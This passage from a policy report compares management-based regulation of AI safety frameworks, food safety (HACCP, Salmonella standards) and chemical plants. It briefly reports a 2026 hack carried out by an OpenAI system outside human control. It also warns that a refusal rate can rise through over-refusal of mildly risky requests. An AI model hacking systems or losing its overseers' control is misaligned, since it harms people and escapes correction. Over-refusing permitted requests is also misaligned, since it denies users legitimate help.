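The firm would now rather not plan, even if planning cost nothing. The public gets neither the $2 million safety measure nor the change that would also have benefited the firm.

A large enough penalty for not planning can solve this. If planning costs $50,000, the firm expects to lose $150,000 by planning, so the expected penalty for not planning, P1, must be higher than that. If the government catches only one in ten firms that fail to plan, the fine itself must exceed $1.5 million.

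The penalty for not acting matters too. Suppose the firm expects to pay only $1 million if it ignores the costly safety measure, so it would rather pay that than spend $2 million on the measure. Planning is then worth (10% × $1 million) − (10% × $1 million), or zero before counting its cost. The firm stands to lose less by looking, but it won't adopt the costly measure if it finds one.

Firms can also plan badly on purpose. A firm that knows about a hidden hazard has little reason to write it down if inspectors are unlikely to notice it and fixing it would be expensive. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that if the government requires firms to carry out their plans, it must also set at least some requirements for the planning itself, so that it can see how a firm reached its conclusions.

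The same problem affects a framework that commits an AI developer to act on dangerous findings. Testing a model is like planning, and delaying its release or adding expensive safeguards is like the forced spending. A developer that expects to lose months of sales after a bad result has a reason to test lightly, set the threshold high, or treat an ambiguous result as a pass. A strict commitment therefore deserves a high grade only if the developer also searches hard for the capabilities that would trigger it. A grader would want to know who chooses the tests and how hard testers try to bring out everything a model can do.

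Companies don't always follow this incentive. Developers need to know what their models can do to sell them, and a danger they overlook may later drive customers away. OpenAI disclosed Astra's "Critical" result even though it triggered extra safeguards. Staff may also care about safety for its own sake, which a model of profits leaves out. But outsiders only hear about the findings that companies make and disclose, so they can infer little from one candid announcement about the tests that nobody ran.

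The model also supports an argument for softer frameworks. A developer that promises only to report what it finds has less to lose from a bad result, and so less reason to avoid finding one. Anthropic might test more candidly now that it no longer promises to pause unilaterally. But under a softer framework, an alarming result may not lead to any action.

### What current laws punish

A law on AI safety frameworks could punish a developer for having no plan, having a poor plan or breaking its plan. California, New York and the European Union have each chosen a different combination of these.

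California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and risks from models used inside the company. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of those internal risks.

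A developer that violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. According to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), the same penalties apply if a developer fails to publish a compliant framework, fails to report a serious incident, or makes a materially false statement about its risks or compliance. False statements are exempt if they were reasonable and made in good faith.

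The law mostly allows poor plans. A framework that ignored one of the ten topics wouldn't comply, but the law doesn't say how dangerous a model may be or how well a safeguard must work. A developer could set its thresholds far too high and still satisfy the wording. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that the July 2025 version of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". Vague requirements are a common problem with management-based rules. Inspectors struggle to enforce loose criteria consistently, but very precise criteria take away the freedom for firms that justified this kind of rule.

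A developer can also change its plan instead of breaking it. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, but it doesn't need permission. A developer with an unwelcome test result might therefore loosen the relevant commitment. Having to do so publicly may discourage some companies, but P2 in the model is much lower when a firm can rewrite the commitment it was about to break.

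The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the lowest that counts as large, takes in about $1.4 million a day. Several violations would cost more, and a public lawsuit could do further damage, but a single fine is unlikely to outweigh the profit from releasing a major model. Lawmakers originally proposed a maximum of $10 million. The Assembly committee lists the reduction among the amendments to the bill, along with a change that limits some types of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm.

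Under that definition, for example, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. SB 53 therefore didn't cover a hack that an OpenAI system carried out in 2026, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The state's attorney general will then be able to sue large developers that fail to meet reporting obligations or make false statements. Penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Morrison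 Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The original bill set these limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to the firm's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

Morrison Foerster's summary of the grounds for a lawsuit under New York's law doesn't include a developer breaking its own framework, which California's law explicitly lists. But a developer that broke its framework and claimed to have followed it would still be making a false statement. New York may also become stricter without passing another law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority" for the state's Department of Financial Services, which might use it to specify what a good framework must contain.

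The EU's AI Act puts more weight on what a developer's safety framework achieves. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *From Principles to Rules*). A developer could therefore follow its framework perfectly and still breach the Act if the framework left a serious risk untreated.

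The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary. Developers that sign it commit to writing and following a safety framework, and can use the code to show that they comply with the Act; those that don't sign must show this another way. A missing or broken framework is therefore more a sign that the developer may be failing in its duties under the Act than an offence in itself. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict access to the market (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*).

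| As of December 2026 | No plan | Poor plan | Broken plan | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Punishable | Punishable only if it doesn't cover what the law requires | Punishable | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Punishable if it breaches a reporting obligation | Depends on future state rules | Punishable at least if the developer lies about it | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
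| EU AI Act | Punishable if the developer fails to meet the Act's duties in another way | Punishable if it fails to assess or mitigate systemic risk | Punishable if the developer then fails in the Act's duties | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU could fine a company with $10 billion in revenue up to $300 million, while California could fine it up to $1 million for one violation. Deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught and on how willing officials are to impose large fines, so the real difference could be smaller.

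In scenario D of Coglianese and Lazer's model, the government has to judge the quality of a firm's planning as well as enforce the plan. If it can't judge the planning, Coglianese and Lazer expect firms to write plans that keep their own costs low, and then to follow them. The American laws are weakest at judging planning. An AI developer in California could write and follow such a plan without violating SB 53.

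### Should AI laws set firmer limits?

Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based rules for AI because prescriptive rules require regulators to know the right answer in advance. For example, if a rule bans the use of data about race to prevent discrimination, a model can still learn to discriminate from postcodes, and the ban might make it harder for developers to find the problem. They compare prescriptive rules to guardrails, which only work if the road stays in the same place, and management-based rules to a dog's leash, which allows some freedom but needs a person to hold it.

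Coglianese and Crum's version of management-based regulation could be demanding. Firms would have to document what their systems are for, look for ways they could fail, test them under attack and monitor them after release. Auditors or regulators could inspect the records, and firms might need official approval of their management plans for systems with a bad history. They also accept some prescriptive rules for problems with an obvious remedy. For example, a law could require chatbots to give crisis line details when someone asks for help with self-harm.

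In 2024 Schuett and colleagues examined a slightly different choice, between broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and specific rules, such as a required protocol for testing dangerous capabilities. Rules are clearer and easier to enforce, but they go out of date and can encourage firms to tick boxes. Principles adapt better but give firms less certainty and cost more to enforce. They recommended that governments start mostly with principles, supervise developers closely, and build their own expertise quickly. The law would then probably become more specific over time.

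This advice depended on seven assumptions, including that the risks were poorly understood, that many safety practices were new, that developers' incentives differed from the public's, and that regulators would be better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues accepted that more rules might be preferable if people disputed these assumptions. Some of the assumptions have probably weakened since 2024, because developers now have enough practices in common for lawmakers to turn a few into minimum requirements.

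SB 53 doesn't quite follow this approach. Schuett and colleagues wanted the law to begin with a duty to develop AI safely, under close supervision. California instead began by requiring developers to publish a plan and follow it, leaving out the safety duty that would let a regulator call a plan inadequate.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to this gap. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the group argues that a federal law should stop developers from releasing models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risks" and let federal agencies set and enforce formal standards, including minimum safety measures. It also worries about how the law's definitions are updated, since SB 53 has a state agency recommend new ones each year but relies on the legislature to adopt them.

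Another critical paper, *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues more broadly that AI risk management is producing technical routines that suit large companies and the experts they employ, without reducing harm enough. This worry fits scenario D, where firms left to design their own plans tend to choose convenient measures.

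Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to gather evidence before setting stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, argues that lawmakers risk locking in bad policies if they act too early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 makes companies disclose how they manage risk and helps the government check what they say. The report says the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

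This is a good argument for disclosure, but politics also shaped the laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that matched existing industry practice passed. California's governor vetoed an earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. So the choice of management-based rules isn't strong evidence that lawmakers judged them more effective than the alternatives.

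California is already considering firmer limits. In September 2026, after new laws on AI auditors and on organisations that independently assess AI models for safety, the governor issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out the resulting proposals in November. The proposals, which are not yet law, would have the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and let officials order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

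Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also override state AI laws, so it could replace California's approach before the state has learned much from it.

The two sides partly agree. Coglianese and Crum allow for fixed rules and official approval of plans, while Americans for Responsible Innovation wants agencies to develop standards from practices that companies already follow. They disagree more sharply over who should decide how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 leaves that decision to the developer, whereas a ban on unreasonable risk would give the final say to a regulator or a court.

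Coglianese and Lazer's two conditions don't settle that question. They help a government choose between rules once it has a goal, and they explain why it may struggle to tell firms which methods to use. A government could let developers choose their own tests and safeguards and still set the level of risk the public has to bear.

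## What did management rules achieve in food safety?

American meat plants design their own controls under HACCP, but the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) also limits how many of their samples may test positive for Salmonella, a bacterium from animals' guts that causes food poisoning. Fruit juice and seafood have separate HACCP rules. These rules have produced a lot of evidence on whether firms plan well, whether they follow their plans, and whether fewer people fall ill.

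### HACCP in a chicken plant

*Meat and Poultry* (2002), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), lists seven parts that every HACCP plan must have. The table applies the seven parts to an invented plant that slaughters chickens and sells them raw.

| Part of the plan | What the plant might do |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Draw a flow chart from the birds' arrival to packing, and list what could go wrong at each step. For example, Salmonella can spread when machines remove the guts, and a broken machine can leave metal in the meat. |
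| Critical control points | Pick the steps where it can prevent, remove or reduce a hazard. For Salmonella, it picks an acid bath for the carcasses. |
| Critical limits | Set a minimum strength for the acid and a minimum time in the bath. |
| Monitoring | Have a worker measure both every hour. |
| Corrective action | If the acid is too weak at 11:00, hold every bird treated since 10:00, treat them again, and fix the faulty pump. |
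| Verification | Check that the meter is accurate, and test carcasses for Salmonella before and after the bath. |
| Records | Keep the readings, corrections and test results for inspectors. |

The first three parts establish that the procedure is *written*. Monitoring, corrections and records help show that staff *follow* it. But if the plant has set the minimum acid strength too low, Salmonella will survive however well staff follow the procedure.

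A plant therefore also has to validate its controls. According to *Constituent Update* (2026), a newsletter from USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the plant needs scientific support that the treatment controls Salmonella under stated conditions, and it must demonstrate that it can achieve the intended result in its own building. Validation gives evidence that a control is effective, but whether the control is adequate depends on how much Salmonella is acceptable on raw chicken, and a plant can't decide that for the public in its own plan.

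### Did contamination and illness fall?

Salmonella in meat and foodborne illness both fell around the time USDA introduced HACCP, but the data don't show how much HACCP contributed. USDA tested meat before and after the change and found that Salmonella had become about 10 to 60% less common, depending on the product. Illness from seven types of foodborne bacteria fell by a combined 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer, who collected these figures, warn that the figures don't control for other changes in those years. The 23% also covers illness from all foods, including many with no HACCP rule. And because USDA introduced Salmonella limits alongside HACCP, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of planning from that of the limits.

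In *The Interplay of Regulation and Marketing Incentives in Providing Food Safety*, a study for USDA, Ollinger and Moore (2009) tried to separate some of the causes of improved food safety. They measured a plant's control over food safety by the share of its samples that tested positive for Salmonella. They credited about a third of the fall in positive samples to process regulations, which include sanitation and other safety tasks, and about two thirds to managers' own actions, such as investing in equipment.

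That two thirds of the improvement was not necessarily all voluntary. Managers may have bought better equipment because they worried about failing USDA's Salmonella tests, and Ollinger and Moore didn't study the effect of those tests. The shares also varied widely between plants. Process regulations accounted for at least half of the control of contamination in about a quarter of plants, and for all of it in some. The study supports the claim that process rules reduced contamination, but how much they mattered depended heavily on what a plant's managers were already doing.

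The strongest evidence on how management rules affected illness comes from juice. *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) uses national data on foodborne illnesses and outbreaks from 1998 to 2008 to estimate that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 juice-related illnesses a year. It also finds that the rule's benefits compared favourably with its costs.

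Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group covered by a rule with the change in a group that isn't. Suppose illnesses from juice fell by 600 a year after the rule, while illnesses from a comparison group of foods fell by 100. The estimated effect of the rule would be 500 fewer illnesses. The comparison removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as a general improvement in kitchen hygiene. The estimate can still be wrong if juice would have followed a different trend without the rule, for example because several big outbreaks happened just before it.

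HACCP may not explain the whole effect, because the juice rule also includes a performance standard. Most processors must treat juice to reduce the most worrying germs by a factor of 100,000. Still, Minor and Parrett's result is good evidence that the rule as a whole was *effective* against both the harm itself and a proxy for it, though it doesn't show that the remaining illnesses were few enough to accept.

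### What inspectors found

In 2000 and 2001, FSIS reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth. GAO found that 44 of them had significant violations in their HACCP plans. The hazard analysis was incomplete in 42 of those 44 plants, and the plan didn't adequately identify the critical control points in 35. One slaughter plant named a biological hazard in arriving animals but listed USDA's own inspections as the control.

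FSIS had picked these 47 plants for potentially serious safety risks. Thirty-one had failed two Salmonella test series in a row, eight had Listeria in ready-to-eat products, four had a dangerous type of E. coli in ground beef, and four raised other concerns. Because these plants were far from typical, the finding that 94% had seriously flawed plans can't be extended to all American plants. The reviews also can't show that flawed plans caused the contamination, since FSIS didn't look at plants with good test results in the same depth.

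Plants without a known contamination problem seem to have had gaps too. FSIS separately reviewed random samples of plants in each district to check its inspectors' work. In three districts, about 91% of the sampled plants had deficiencies in basic requirements that inspectors hadn't recorded. A common one was a hazard analysis without enough supporting documents. These deficiencies may have been milder than those in the 47 plants, but they make an incomplete plan weaker evidence that a plant is dangerous.

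The hazards a plan leaves out may be a more useful sign. Fifteen of the 47 plants had not identified the germ that prompted the review as a likely hazard. One of them had failed two series of Salmonella tests and still didn't list Salmonella, which FSIS's reviewers called "egregious". An inspector who checked only whether a hazard analysis existed would give this plant full marks. A grader of AI safety frameworks could make the same mistake by rewarding a long list of risks without checking it against problems the developer's models have already had.

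A clean inspection record was also weak evidence that a plant was carrying out HACCP properly. In fiscal year 2001, inspectors recorded no HACCP violations at 55% of the country's roughly 5,000 plants. FSIS officials were surprised, and one said that inspectors who found nothing for a year might not understand their job. In-depth reviews found serious problems with how 43 plants carried out HACCP, and 10 of those plants had no recorded violations in the previous 12 months.

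Enforcement was slow even when the problem was obvious. Plants that failed two Salmonella test series in a row took an average of 20 months from the first failure to complete and pass a third. When FSIS suspended a plant, it usually put the suspension on hold so the plant could keep operating while fixing the problem. FSIS's guidance allowed 90 days for this, but these holds averaged 10 months in the three districts GAO examined.

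Seafood plants had similar trouble under their HACCP rule, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced in December 1997. *Was It Something I Ate?* (Alberini, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2005) analysed 14,255 inspections up to June 2002. The rule did get more plans written. Among plants that needed a plan, the share that had one rose from 65% in the first year to 84% in the fifth. But plants still failed at least one HACCP requirement in 46% of all inspections, although the yearly figure fell from almost 54% in 1998 to 41% in 2001.

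In about 17% of the seafood inspections, the plant's sanitation records didn't match the conditions the inspector saw. But inspectors often couldn't check the records against production. The FDA visited about once a year to examine one product line, and Coglianese and Lazer report that in about half of cases the plant wasn't running that line on the day. The inspector could then only read the paperwork, with little to compare it with.

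The FDA had expected HACCP to help it enforce its older sanitation standards. Alberini and colleagues tested this and found no evidence that plants that met the HACCP requirements at one inspection were more likely to meet the sanitation standards at the next. The prospect of an inspection made plants more likely to comply with the sanitation standards, but its effect on HACCP compliance wasn't statistically significant.

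Illness from germs associated with seafood rose after 2000, while illness from germs associated with meat, dairy products and eggs declined. The rise doesn't prove that HACCP failed in seafood, because there was no comparison group. The early figures for meat had the same limitation, so they didn't prove that HACCP worked there.

### Why inspectors couldn't judge the plans

An inspector can check whether staff follow a plan by comparing it with the records and with what happens on the factory floor. The inspector can spot some lapses without knowing microbiology, such as a missing noon entry when the plan requires hourly readings.

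Judging the design is much harder. In the invented chicken plant, the inspector would have to know whether that strength of acid still kills enough Salmonella after hundreds of dirty carcasses have gone through the bath, and whether the hazard analysis missed another source of contamination. The answers would also differ between plants, because each writes its own plan.

FSIS had known since HACCP began that its inspectors didn't collectively have these skills, so it didn't expect them to assess the science. Nearly half of its 7,500 inspectors still worked on slaughter lines, where they checked carcasses by sight, touch and smell. Paul Johnson, who led a council of inspectors' unions, said inspectors had repeatedly asked for training to judge companies' plans. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, he said the agency replied that evaluating the plans wasn't the government's role.

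In October 2001 FSIS introduced consumer safety officers with the scientific training to review plans. By May 2002 it had 32 of them, and one official estimated that it might need 500. The district office in Alameda, California, had two officers for more than 500 plants and expected the reviews to take at least four years. Coglianese and Lazer point out that, with such delays, a plant might change its plan and operate for years before anyone qualified reviewed the new one.

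The officers found many problems in the plants they did review. In one district, they had reviewed 59 plants by June 2002. FSIS suspended three, warned 17 that it intended to take enforcement action, and told 24 to reassess their plans within 30 days. The officers had started with plants that showed signs of trouble, so this isn't a representative sample either. USDA accepted GAO's recommendations but thought the report gave it too little credit for its progress. The findings describe HACCP's early years, not the system today.

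For those years, there is fairly strong evidence that plants wrote plans, though many were incomplete. The evidence that plants followed them is weaker, because inspectors missed many violations. Ordinary inspections provided almost no evidence that the plans were effective, because inspectors didn't judge the science behind them.

### Cleaner chicken

Salmonella tests let USDA check a plant's results without judging its plan. Under the original system, an inspector took one sample each production day until the series was complete, which meant 51 samples for a plant producing broilers (chickens raised for meat). The plant failed if too many were positive. After a second failure in a row, it had to reassess its HACCP plan.

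USDA soon found it harder to punish plants for failing its Salmonella tests. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case involving Supreme Beef Processors, that the Salmonella standards went beyond USDA's legal authority because the tests partly measured contamination already on the raw meat when it arrived at a processing plant.

From 2008 to 2010, USDA also named on its website the chicken plants with mediocre or poor Salmonella results, and in 2011 it set a stricter standard. The share of broiler samples that tested positive fell from about 14% in 2006 to 2% in 2014. USDA ERS's *Improved performance on pathogen tests by chicken plants correlated with regulatory actions* links 75% of the decline, or about 9 of the 12 percentage points, to the timing of these two policies, after accounting for factors such as plant size and age. A match in timing is weaker evidence than a comparison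 with plants outside the policies, but the decline was large and came when one would expect it.

In the later *FSIS Poultry Exploratory Sampling Program Report*, Boynton, Haro and colleagues compared two birds from the same flock, one taken before the main antibacterial treatments and one after chilling. Among 4,660 pairs, 62.6% of the first birds and 5.0% of the second had Salmonella. This is good evidence that the treatments modern plants use are effective at removing Salmonella from carcasses.

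Boynton and colleagues report that Salmonella has become 50% less common on American poultry since the performance standards began, but the rate of Salmonella illness attributed to poultry has stayed about level. The US government aimed to cut foodborne Salmonella illness by 25% by 2020, missed that target, and set it again for 2030.

Outbreak data support the same conclusion. A study in the *Journal of Food Protection* counted 366 Salmonella outbreaks linked to chicken between 1998 and 2022, with 10,344 illnesses and 12 deaths. The number of outbreaks stayed largely unchanged over the period, according to Food Safety News' *Salmonella illnesses attributed to chicken have remained unchanged for decades*. Outbreaks account for only a small share of Salmonella illnesses, because most cases are never linked to an outbreak.

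Positive samples fell while illness stayed level, so the fall in samples can't be treated as a fall in illness. The standards may still have helped public health, because illness might have risen without them. They were *effective* at reducing positive samples, but the evidence that they were effective against illness is weak. The government missed its own target, which suggests that the remaining risk isn't *adequately* low.

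### Why illness may not have fallen

One possible explanation is that the standards are based on how many samples test positive, not on how much bacteria they contain. A chicken with a trace of Salmonella counts the same as a heavily contaminated one. If heavily contaminated chickens cause most illness, a plant could improve its score a lot by cleaning up only the lightly contaminated ones, with little benefit to the public.

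Boynton and colleagues counted the bacteria in some of their positive samples. Early in processing, 18.4% of these samples had more than 10 colony-forming units (roughly, living bacteria) per millilitre of the liquid used to rinse the bird. After chilling, 15.7% did. Processing made contaminated birds much rarer but made little difference to the share of them that were heavily contaminated.

Even so, the share of birds that were heavily contaminated fell from about 11.5% to about 0.8%, if the counted samples were typical. This explanation works only if such birds did not become much rarer over the years. FSIS can't easily tell whether they did, because it changed its counting method after an earlier study in 2008. In a trial on samples containing 5 units per millilitre, the new method gave an average of 12.3.

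Differences between varieties of Salmonella, called serotypes, may matter too. Some make people ill far more often than others, but the standards treat them all alike. A plant gets as much credit for removing Kentucky, which is common in chickens but rarely causes illness in Americans, as for removing Enteritidis, one of the most common serotypes in human infections.

In the FSIS study, Enteritidis, a serotype common in human infections, made up 4.4% of the Salmonella found early in processing and 9.4% of what remained after chilling. If we apply these shares to the positive samples, the proportion of birds with Enteritidis fell about sixfold during processing, while the proportion with any Salmonella fell more than 12-fold. The pass rate would therefore exaggerate the benefit to consumers. The share of Typhimurium, which is also common in human infections, rose from 8.9% to 11.2%, though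 this could be due to chance. But the share of Infantis, another serotype common in human infections, fell by about half.

American shops mostly sold whole chickens until the early 1980s, but parts such as breasts and wings are now much more common. Cutting up a bird can spread bacteria from one piece to another, and a test on the whole carcass misses any contamination that happens later. Among the 194 outbreaks in which investigators identified the type of chicken, parts caused 69%, or 5.6 times as many as their sales volume would predict. FSIS now has standards for parts as well.

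People also eat more chicken, about 55 pounds each in 2019, up from 22 pounds in 1970. This could hide some of the benefit of cleaner meat, but probably not all of it. If contamination halved and nothing else changed, people would have to eat twice as much chicken for illness to stay the same. Consumption took decades to more than double, and much of that time passed before the Salmonella standards existed.

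These explanations can all be partly true, but none is firmly proven. The first two would also apply to AI. For example, if a developer reports how often its model refuses dangerous requests, that rate could rise because the model refuses more mildly risky requests, even if it still answers the few that could help someone cause a disaster.

### US policy in 2026

FSIS proposed a rule, the *Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products* (2024), to fix the first two problems. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *2024 Election Impact and Congressional Outlook Report*, the rule would have banned the sale of raw poultry that had more than 10 colony-forming units of Salmonella per gram or millilitre and also contained a serotype of particular concern. This limit would have tracked harm more closely than a positive or negative test result.

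FSIS withdrew the proposal in April 2025, after receiving more than 7,000 public comments. Critics had questioned the agency's legal authority, the science and the cost, according to *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. FSIS said it still supported reducing illness but needed to reconsider how to do it.

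FSIS had already finalized one limit in April 2024, a maximum of one colony-forming unit of Salmonella per gram for raw breaded and stuffed chicken, which people often undercook because it looks ready to eat. The trade publication Food Safety Magazine reported that FSIS put off enforcement indefinitely in December 2025, saying the available tests were inaccurate and gave too many false positives. Consumer Reports called the delay unfounded and asked USDA to release its information on the tests, which USDA had earlier considered good enough (Beach, 2026, *Consumer Reports wants USDA to release information about Salmonella testing for chicken products*).

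FSIS has since turned back towards management rules. Food Safety Magazine's *USDA-FSIS Announces Pilot Program to Evaluate Salmonella Control Strategies in Raw Poultry Establishments* (2026) reports that the agency announced a voluntary pilot for raw poultry plants on 26 June 2026. A plant can join by adding a validated critical control point for Salmonella to its HACCP plan, or by biomapping. The chicken industry's association explains in NCC Washington Report's *FSIS Launches Salmonella Biomapping Pilot for Poultry Processing Establishments* (2026) that biomapping means testing at many points along the line to find where Salmonella levels rise and fall. Under both options, FSIS asks for evidence that a plant's controls work, which the early HACCP inspections mostly lacked.

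The pilot also changes how FSIS applies its existing standards. FSIS normally judges a plant on the past 52 weeks of results, but for plants in the pilot the period can be as short as 13 weeks. A shorter period would reveal a change sooner, but luck matters more with fewer samples. FSIS tests chicken carcasses at larger plants about five times a month, which gives around 15 samples in 13 weeks. If 10% of a plant's birds had Salmonella, there would be about a one in five chance that all 15 samples tested negative. Over a year, with 60 samples, the chance would be about 1 in 550.

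The food safety lawyer Bill Marler is unimpressed, writing in *USDA/FSIS Would Rather Measure Salmonella Than Call It What It Is*, "This one measures. It does not decide." FSIS says the data could inform future rules. ProFood World's *FSIS Shifts Salmonella Testing Toward Quantification* reports that by August 2026 the agency was working on tests that count bacteria and focus on the most dangerous serotypes. The existing performance standards still apply, and FSIS still publishes how each poultry plant performs against them.

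## What did management rules achieve in the chemical industry?

Chemical plants harm people in two ways. They routinely release toxic substances, and much more rarely they leak, burn or explode and kill people. American lawmakers have used management-based rules against both problems. The evidence on routine releases is much better, because many plants must report the amounts every year.

### Planning laws and toxic releases

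In the early 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories to plan how they would use fewer toxic chemicals. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act doesn't make factories carry out their plans, so it can reduce pollution only indirectly. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, describe two ways this could happen. Managers may discover changes that save money or reduce the firm's liabilities, or outsiders may learn about the pollution and put pressure on the firm.

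*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear 2007) tested these laws by following just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time. Plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases by more pounds than plants that didn't, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, by creating less toxic waste instead of treating it afterwards. Coglianese and Nash, who heard an earlier version of the study at a conference they organised, report that plants under planning laws cut releases by nearly 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes) more than comparable plants.

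As in the juice study, comparing the two groups removes any trend they shared. But states that passed planning laws may also have had more diligent inspectors or voters who cared more about the environment, and these could have reduced releases at the same time.

It is also unclear how long the effect lasted. Coglianese and Nash give no period for the 60,000 pounds. The figure could come from one round of cheap improvements or from plants that kept finding new ones. If it came from one round, a plant that has already made the cheap improvements may get little from its next plan.

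Another weakness is that the plants measured their own releases and reported them each year to the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal register that supplied the data. If every plant understated its releases by a fifth, the estimated effect would be a fifth too small, but planning would still look useful. A law that changed how plants report would be a more serious problem. A plant that traces its chemicals for the first time may find releases it had missed, which would make the law look worse than it is. A plant may also cut its use of a chemical to just below the level that triggers the law. Coglianese and Nash warn that firms can do this without reducing the danger much.

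Bennear's finding on source reduction suggests that plants changed their operations, which makes it less likely that the drop in releases came only from changes in reporting. But the main result is measured in pounds, and a pound of a mild irritant is less harmful than a pound of a carcinogen. The study is therefore stronger evidence that planning laws reduced reported releases than that they improved people's health.

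A separate evaluation of voluntary pollution prevention programmes, in which governments offer firms support such as technical help, found that state programmes reduced the average facility's annual releases by 11–15%. Technical help worked only for chemicals that conventional rules didn't already cover. Filing fees and penalties for failing to report also made a difference, but only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Comparing these percentages with Bennear's results, which are in pounds, would require knowing how much the plants released to begin with. Both studies found reductions, but neither suggests that planning or advice came close to eliminating the problem.

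Coglianese and Nash conclude that management-based strategies deserve more use but are too weak and unreliable to be the mainstay of environmental protection. The other studies at their conference had mixed results:

- A survey of 3,200 factories found that those whose customers made them adopt an environmental management system reported more progress on energy, recycling and spills, but not on other measures.
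- About 300 metal finishing firms joined a voluntary federal programme and reported large improvements, but many of these came before the programme began in 1998.
- The Charles River in Boston became much cleaner after the federal government set a public goal for it, partly because officials also stepped up inspections and enforcement.

Many people at the conference thought that the biggest environmental gains require large investments, and that a duty to plan is unlikely to produce those investments by itself. Coglianese and Lazer's model would also suggest the second point.

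### Two rules against major accidents

A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,500 people in 1984, and an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 in 1989. In 1990 Congress ordered two agencies to write rules to prevent such accidents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, issued its process safety management standard in 1992. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which protects the public and the environment, issued the Risk Management Program rule in 1996.

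EPA built its rule on OSHA's, so the most dangerous sites have many of the same duties under both.

| Duty | What a plant must do | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Work out how a process could leak, burn or explode | OSHA, adopted by EPA |
| Management of change | Check for new dangers before altering equipment or procedures | OSHA, adopted by EPA |
| Mechanical integrity | Inspect, test and maintain equipment | OSHA, adopted by EPA |
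| Hot work permits | Authorise welding and similar work before it starts | OSHA, adopted by EPA |
| Training | Train staff to run the process safely | OSHA, adopted by EPA |
| Release scenarios | Estimate whom a worst-case release, and a more likely one, could reach | EPA |
| Emergency response | Prepare a response and coordinate it with public responders | OSHA, extended by EPA |
| Management system | Put a qualified person in charge of the whole programme | EPA |
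| Accident history | Report the past five years of accidents | EPA |

In the plans that sites filed in 2004 and 2005, the worst-case toxic release could reach about 36,500 people on average. Half of these releases could reach fewer than 1,665 people, but the largest could reach 12 million.

Accident history matters most for judging the rules. OSHA's standard doesn't require plants to report accidents to the agency, so it produced almost no data on its results. EPA's rule required these reports, and researchers led from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School spent years analysing them.

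### Did accidents fall?

OSHA predicted that its standard would reduce risk by 80% within ten years and prevent 264 deaths a year. EPA thought this was optimistic and assumed that OSHA's standard would achieve a 50% reduction. It then reasoned that its own rule would roughly double what firms spent on safety and halve the remaining damage, for a total reduction of 75%.

*Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007) checked these predictions against the reports of 10,446 sites that filed plans in both 1999–2000 and 2004–05. Each filing covers roughly the previous five years.

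| | First filing | Second filing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported accidents | 1,477 | 1,160 | −21% |
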